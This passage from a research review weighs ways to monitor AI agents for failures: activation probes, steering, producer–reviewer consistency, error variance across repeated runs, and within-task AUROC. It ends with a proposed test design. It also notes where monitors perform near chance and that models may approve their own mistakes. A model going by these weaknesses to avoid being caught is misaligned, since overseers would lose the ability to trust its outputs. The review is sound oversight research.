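Pooling improved the results considerably. When Tang and colleagues took the highest probability within each labelled stretch of text, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. At a 10% false alarm rate, the probes detected 77% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. But this method relied on labels marking where each stretch began and ended, which a monitor would not have while the model is reasoning.

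Picking the kind of conflict that was active most often in a response usually identified the kind present in the input. In two models, this worked for every conflict between text and learned knowledge. In one of them, 25% of conflicts between image and text were misidentified as conflicts between image and learned knowledge. Every input contained a conflict, so the test does not measure how often the method would report a conflict when there is none.

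Tang and colleagues also used a probe to steer the model away from conflict. At each step, they multiplied the probability of each likely next token by

e^(αP)

where P is the probe's probability that the token leads to no conflict, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 2, a token with P = 0.9 gains a factor of e, about 2.7, over one with P = 0.4.

In one model, this steering reduced the measured rate of image-text conflicts from 10% to 2%, but the rate of conflicts between text and learned knowledge stayed at about 15%. A separate language model checked the facts in the responses and found about 30% fewer obvious errors when the steering favoured the source that the benchmark treats as reliable. Steering towards the other source mostly had little effect or made the responses worse. The fall in errors is better evidence of a benefit than the fall in conflict, as with a disagreement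 penalty.

### When a model checks its own work

Many agents produce work and then review it with the same model. This gives two views of the work, and developers may take agreement between them as a sign of quality. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether ten models apply a concept the same way as producer and as reviewer. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid.

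They ran 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts and corrected the agreement rate for chance:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For a yes-or-no judgement, 80% agreement becomes (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6 after correcting for chance. The average across models was 0.40 for the "none of the above" test and 0.89 for valid examples, so agreement depends heavily on the test.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then found that models with higher agreement more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after controlling for the models' accuracy on ordinary medical questions. In their fitted statistical model, raising agreement by 0.2 multiplies the odds of a mistake by about 1.25, which would raise a 20% mistake rate to about 24%.

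A shared error could explain this. If a model's concept of good medical advice does not include when to call an ambulance, it may leave that warning out when it writes the advice and fail to flag the omission when it reviews it. The two roles then agree because both rely on the same incomplete concept. A result from Mancoridis and Hitzig fits this explanation. The link between agreement and mistakes became much weaker when they left out a test of whether a model endorses its own correct answers if the reasoning is incomplete.

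A general tendency to approve could also produce the pattern, because it would raise a model's agreement and lead the model to approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept. The data are also observational and cover only ten models.

The link holds across models, but once the analysis accounted for differences between models, a model's agreement on a concept did not predict how often it made mistakes involving that concept (p = 0.66). Agreement may therefore help a developer compare models, but this study does not support using it to decide which of an agent's outputs to check.

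### Inconsistent and systematic failures

Repeating a task can reveal a failure only if the agent's behavior varies between attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error.

One of their experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems on which automated tests check an agent's solution. Each model attempted every problem 30 times. If a particular test passes in a share m of the attempts, its error is

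1 − m = (1 − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Two random attempts give different results on the test with probability 2m(1 − m), which is twice the variance.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Two attempts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
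| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 18% |

If the agent always fails a test, comparing its attempts reveals nothing. If it passes 90% of the time, almost all of its error comes from inconsistency between attempts, but two attempts have different results only 18% of the time.

Error-incoherence generally rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across multiple-choice questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. Harder problems often lead to longer attempts, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each problem by whether they took more or fewer actions than the median. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their average scores were similar. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.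 The main models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, so the results may differ for newer ones.

Repeated sampling looks promising for long tasks, because a growing share of the errors on them can appear as differences between attempts. Averaging E answers to multiple-choice questions reduced variance to about 1/E of its original value without changing the bias. But an agent often can't average its actions, because it can't undo an email or a payment and try again.

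The result is less encouraging for comparing two views within one run, because an error can vary between runs without making the views disagree within any of them. For example, an agent may look up order 4471 instead of 4417 through a random slip that would not recur in a second run. After that, both views in the first run contain the wrong order.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that consistent outputs may still drift steadily away from reality. Hägele and colleagues can count a steady error as bias because their tasks have known answers. In open-ended work without such answers, the same error would look like reliable behaviour. The objection applies equally to disagreement scores, though Kinne does not measure how often agents drift this way.

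### The closest tests on tool use

No published study up to October 2026 appears to have tested whether conflict between two internal representations predicts failure in tool-using agents over long runs. The closest work examines single decisions. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it will call one. They counted a tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it.

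Four small models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call a calculator it needed on 39.0% of arithmetic problems and called one unnecessarily on 15.0%. Most of the mismatches arose after the first probe had correctly indicated whether the model needed a tool. In the late layers that determine the next action, the two probes read nearly perpendicular directions in the activations.

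A conflict score could flag cases where one probe indicates that the model needs a tool and the other indicates that it won't call one. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. Their mismatch rate also isn't an error rate, because by their definition a model that solves a problem in nine out of ten attempts needs a tool, even though it will usually be right without one.

The gap between judgement and action may also be smaller in models that reason before acting. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether they need a tool with the calls they make. On tasks that always require a tool, one version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.6 percentage points. In the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points.

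Other work compares beliefs with actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs about its surroundings from its activations and its reports, and finds that its actions do not always match those beliefs. A probe may capture only part of what governs an action, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model obtained with the payoff available from acting on the belief the probe extracted. This comparison can show that the model failed to use available information, but not that a conflict score would predict which runs fail.

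*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to a tool's reply when given only the tool's specification with the probability it assigns when also given the run so far. The history made all 53 unaltered replies easier to predict. For one kind of inconsistent reply, it made the reply harder to predict in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had appeared earlier in the run. This may help detect faulty tools, but detecting the agent's own mistakes is a different problem.

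Single probes can also detect bad tool calls. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers generalise to kinds of error absent from their training data, and *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) uses activations to detect errors in real time. A conflict score would have to improve on these probes to justify using a second representation.

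### What a decisive test would require

Comparing successful and failed runs from many different tasks can make a poor detector look good. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two software tasks that an agent attempts ten times each. It solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, using no information about what the agent does, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 within each task.

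They therefore compare only runs of the same task by the same model:

within-task AUROC = Σ (successes × failures × AUROC for the task) / Σ (successes × failures)

On one large collection of runs, a predictor based on task difficulty scored 0.945 overall but 0.50 among runs of the same task. Early in a run, all the monitors tested, including probes on activations, scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. Stopping suspicious runs early would have increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor had scored roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

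Later steps can be more informative. On the same collection, the score of a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, though on another collection it stayed at chance. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) found 515 model-task combinations in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Partway through each run, a monitor measured how closely the agent's tool calls matched those shared by successful runs. Restarting the third of runs that matched least closely raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, or about three points across all runs. But this method needs earlier successful runs for comparison.

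A direct test of conflict between two views could build on these designs:

1. Run an agent with open weights ten times on each of several hundred tasks, and save its activations. Train any probes on separate tasks.
2. Choose the two views and the conflict score before looking at the results. One view could use the full history, and the other only the original request and the tools' replies. Both would estimate whether the next action advances the task.
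3. Label the outcome of every run. Ask people to mark the first step that led to each failure, and to accept any reasonable action as correct.
4. Compare the conflict score with simpler signals at the same steps and with similar compute: the probability of the chosen action, agreement among several samples of the next action, a single probe and the model's assessment of its own work.
5. Report the within-task AUROC, the share of faultless runs with an alarm, and how many failures the score catches before a consequential action.

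Simpler signals would be strong alternatives to conflict detection. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested action probabilities, agreement between repeated runs and self-assessment with five models on four sets of multi-turn tasks. It found that these methods often remain useful for agents, but unevenly. A comparison with conflict detection should use fixed step numbers rather than points such as "halfway through", because nobody knows during a run how long it will be.

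The test would not need to be very large. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more using 142 tasks, each with both successes and failures in up to ten attempts.

However, matched runs exclude tasks that the agent always fails, which are the clearest cases of systematic error. In the two collections with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, only 41% and 35% of tasks had both successes and failures. To cover systematic errors, researchers could plant a known cause of failure, such as a wrong figure in a document, and compare the conflict score at the same step in runs with and without it.
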